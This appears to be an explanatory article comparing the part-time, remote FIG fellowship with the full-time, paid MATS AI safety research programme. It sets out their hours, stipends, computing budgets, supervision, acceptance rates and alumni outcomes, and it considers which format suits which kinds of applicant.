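FIG and MATS fellows both work with an established researcher for about twelve weeks. MATS fellows work full-time, mostly in Berkeley or London, and MATS pays them. MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, reported 631 alumni when it opened applications for its Winter 2027 cohort.

### What MATS provides

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the terms for the cohort that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. Fellows commit 40 hours a week for twelve weeks and receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all. MATS also covers travel, housing, an office, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. The stipend has risen from $15,000 for the summer 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026).

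MATS fellows also get a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month for non-technical work and $16,000 a month for technical work, which matters most to people who run or train AI models. Elsewhere, MATS gives a single figure of $24,000, which equals three months at the lower rate.

MATS mentors normally meet each fellow for at least an hour a week. Most fellows also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a member of MATS's staff who follows the project and helps when it gets stuck. FIG also offers help with stuck projects, but someone who sees a fellow every week will probably notice problems sooner. MATS fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

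After the first twelve weeks, MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of six or twelve months, which pays $7,680 a month. About 80% of applicants get one. In January 2026, MATS estimated that extensions made up around 60% of all the time fellows spent in the programme. At FIG, whether a fellow can continue depends on the project lead.

MATS's terms are somewhat flexible. It will reduce the commitment to 20 hours a week, with a proportionate stipend, for exceptionally strong candidates who have other serious responsibilities. It also lets some participants work remotely, depending mainly on the mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a cohort that lasted only ten weeks and ended on 4 December.

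The table gives MATS's Winter 2027 terms unless it names another cohort.

| | FIG | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 12 weeks | 12 weeks; 10 in autumn 2026 |
| Hours a week | 5–10 in Spring 2025; 8 or more in Winter 2025 | 40; occasionally 20 |
| Total hours | 60–120 in Spring 2025; at least 96 in Winter 2025 | 480; 400 in autumn 2026 |
| Place | Remote | Berkeley or London; some remote places |
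| Pay | Usually none, though some hosts pay | $19,200 |
| Housing and meals | None advertised | Housing, plus weekday lunch and dinner |
| Computing budget | None advertised | Up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month |
| Supervision | Varies by lead; FIG helps with problems | Weekly mentor meeting, plus a research manager |
| Afterwards | By arrangement with the lead | Funded extension of 6 or 12 months |
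| Subjects | AI policy, philosophy for safe AI, AI sentience | Seven tracks, from experiments on AI models to policy and biosecurity |
| Selection | Applications to projects, then interviews | General application, tests, mentor review, two-sided ranking |

The subjects overlap more than the table suggests. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project offered a FIG project in Spring 2025, and his organisation also supplies mentors to MATS. MATS has no philosophy track, but some of its mentors want philosophical skill. Its Summer 2026 programme includes a stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. The stream's mentor judged applicants roughly by their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, whereas FIG's philosophy projects were often open to people with only one of the two.

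### What the extra hours allow

A MATS fellow works 480 hours, which is four to eight times what FIG asked for in Spring 2025 and five times its Winter 2025 minimum. A six-month extension at the same pace would add about 1,000 more. Even the rare half-time MATS place takes 240 hours.

The gap affects what a fellow can attempt as well as how much they finish. In Anthropic's stream in autumn 2026, fellows had about a week to try out projects before stating which they preferred. That is about 40 hours of work, which would take a FIG fellow four to eight weeks at 5–10 hours a week. A FIG project therefore needs a fairly settled question on the first day, or the fellow will spend half the round looking for one.

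Working few hours a week hinders experiments most because the first attempt often fails. Suppose a fellow tests whether a language model has stable preferences and finds that the answers depend on the order of the options. They have to redesign the test and run it again. If that takes 40 hours, it delays a full-time fellow by one week, compared with five weeks for someone working one day a week.

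If a fellow runs out of time after reading two-thirds of the papers for a literature review, the lead still has a useful summary of those papers, whereas an unfinished experiment may be useless. Policy memos and survey designs also divide into small pieces fairly well.

Experimental work is possible at FIG. The Center for AI Safety told Spring 2025 applicants that its projects usually led to a paper at a top machine-learning conference. But those places were for experienced researchers who could join an established programme and work more than FIG's usual hours. Someone starting alone, with no existing code and five hours a week, is likely to produce much less.

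### One supervisor in both programmes

Patrick Butlin has offered projects through both FIG and MATS on much the same subject, which is what would make an AI system matter morally. FIG listed two of his projects in Spring 2025. Fellows on the first would write an 8 to 15 page literature summary, and fellows on the second would write detailed plans for experiments on AI preferences. The second group could start running experiments within the twelve weeks, but the plans were the main goal. The plans would contribute to a paper on open questions about AI welfare, and the most promising might attract a team and funding.

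Butlin has since moved to Eleos AI, which researches AI consciousness and welfare, and has supervised through MATS while there. In an earlier description of the MATS stream, Butlin wanted people "to conduct experiments" for a new Eleos programme on current AI systems, and offered a one-hour online meeting each week. In the current description, Butlin offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week and welcomes philosophical as well as experimental projects. One possible question is whether the assistant character that a language model plays could deserve moral consideration.

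In the current description, Butlin asks philosophers for evidence of "near-professional skills" and expects experimenters to be able to work rigorously and independently on language models. FIG's literature project was already aimed at graduate students with a strong background in ethics, so the two programmes may differ more in the work participants do than in whom Butlin would accept.

Butlin mainly wanted FIG fellows to plan experiments and MATS fellows to run them. The difference in hours is an obvious explanation, but other things changed too. Eleos had a programme of experiments for fellows to join, MATS could pay for the computing, and researchers had had more time to work out which experiments were worth doing. The philosophical projects are a slightly fairer comparison because they need no equipment. There too, the FIG task was to summarise other people's arguments, while a MATS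 fellow can propose an original project and pursue it for three months.

### Getting into MATS

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first time it took open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The 7% is consistent with the cohort of 98 people reported in *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) and the 1,454 completed applications counted in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of application data.

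By summer 2026, MATS had 2,210 completed applications for about 120 offers, an offer rate of a little over 5%. It had added places, but applications grew faster. MATS now tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7%. Part-time programmes similar to FIG accept closer to 20%.

The MATS process also takes more effort. For the Winter 2027 cohort, candidates wrote a general application and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who passed this first stage and wanted to do experimental research then took further assessments, including a three-to-five-hour coding test. Mentors reviewed the remaining candidates, often with their own interviews and tasks. MATS then matched candidates with mentors using rankings from both. This makes a strong candidate whom several mentors rank second less likely to miss out than under FIG's system.

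More testing doesn't necessarily lead to better selection. MATS (2026) compared people's applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Across three cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Range restriction is a problem here too, so the test may still be useful for ruling out weak candidates. But MATS doesn't seem able to reliably pick out the best of its strong applicants.

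### What MATS alumni go on to do

MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished the programme before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. About 10% have co-founded AI safety organisations, according to its Winter 2027 announcement. FIG has not published equally complete figures about its own fellows.

In an older MATS survey, from 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes replied, 46% of the total. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which adds up to 78%. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

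A 2025 survey had 123 respondents. MATS warns that the survey attracted the more engaged and successful alumni, so the results are best read as an upper bound. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

Selection could explain part of this success, as it could for FIG's alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but that figure includes the weak answer "possibly", and only 8% thought MATS had made the quality much higher.

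### Other combinations of hours and place

FIG is part-time and remote, while MATS is normally full-time and in person, so comparing the two can't show whether hours or location matters more. Other programmes combine hours and location differently.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a full-time fellowship that people can do mostly from home. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lasts three months and pays $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows. Fellows can work in Washington, London or remotely, though everyone must spend the opening period, from 22 February to 5 March, in Washington. This gives remote fellows a chance to get to know their colleagues but rules out anyone who can't travel for nearly two weeks. For summer 2026, IAPS offered part-time places to exceptional candidates.

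The Project Incubator is closer to FIG and is run by Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and possibly sentient AI. In autumn 2026, Sentient Futures asked participants to work remotely for 5–10 hours a week over ten weeks. Each participant had a weekly 30–60 minute call with a mentor, a clearer promise of contact than FIG makes across its projects.

SPAR has the same format as FIG but is much larger. Each cohort has more than 400 participants and 130 mentors, according to the job advertisement *Head of SPAR*. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a three-month programme in which participants choose to commit 5 to 20 hours a week and present their work to AI safety organisations at the end. For spring 2026, SPAR required no previous research experience, although some projects needed particular skills. At 20 hours a week, a SPAR participant works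 as much as a half-time MATS fellow.

FIG's own Oxford groups were part-time and partly in person. That format works in a university city with many interested people, but it wouldn't help someone who is the only person in town thinking about AI policy.

### The case for each format

A government lawyer in Nairobi with two small children, for example, could probably do FIG because it is remote and part-time. MATS would pay for her flights and a private room, but she can't leave her family for three months. A remote full-time fellowship would let her stay at home, but she would have to leave her job. Her knowledge of how regulators work might also be what a FIG project lead needs, and she could keep using it in her job while she learns about AI.

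Part-time work also lets people find out whether research suits them without giving up a salary. If they dislike it, they have lost some evenings and weekends. It is cheap for funders too. One MATS fellow's stipend and $24,000 computing budget come to $43,200, before housing, food or staff. At that rate, FIG's entire December 2024 grant would cover about five people.

Trying research part-time can mislead people about how well it suits them. Five hours of research after a full week's work may mostly test how much energy someone has left, so a person who would thrive as a full-time researcher could conclude that they are slow. At the start of each session, fellows also have to remember where they left off. If that takes half an hour, a fellow with one five-hour session a week loses a tenth of their research time to it.

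MATS avoids much of this. One alumnus found it "amazing" to concentrate on research for two months without worrying about food or logistics. In the 2024 survey, 82% of respondents said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or added a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. FIG can arrange calls and co-working sessions, but it can't easily reproduce dinner conversations with people who spent the day on similar problems.

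Mentors have a reason to prefer full-time fellows, since a weekly one-hour meeting supports 40 hours of research at MATS but only 5 to 10 at FIG. Some FIG leads meet their fellows less often, but beginners then get less help.

Still, the MATS surveys covered only people who had been able to attend. Thirty per cent of the 2024 respondents would have come without a stipend, which suggests that many had savings or few obligations. Their enthusiasm for living and working together is weak evidence of what would help the lawyer in Nairobi. Some of the benefits alumni named, such as a reference and a stronger CV, don't depend on sharing a building.

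Full-time work has drawbacks that a stipend doesn't make up for. One MATS alumnus said that leaving for a while to work on something unrelated had somewhat damaged their relationship with their PhD supervisor. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their job.

People can also do FIG first and MATS later. MATS advises applicants who need research experience to try programmes such as SPAR first, and a FIG project could also prepare them if it led to a good piece of writing and a reference. Using FIG as preparation seems better than treating it as a smaller version of MATS.

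FIG suits people who have useful expertise, can't or don't want to leave their job, and would be happy with a well-defined question. MATS discourages applicants who mainly want tightly scoped tasks with clear answers, and suits people who already feel fairly sure about research, can be away for three months and want to run experiments or develop their own idea. They probably gain little by doing FIG first unless MATS rejects them, which is the most likely result at current acceptance rates.
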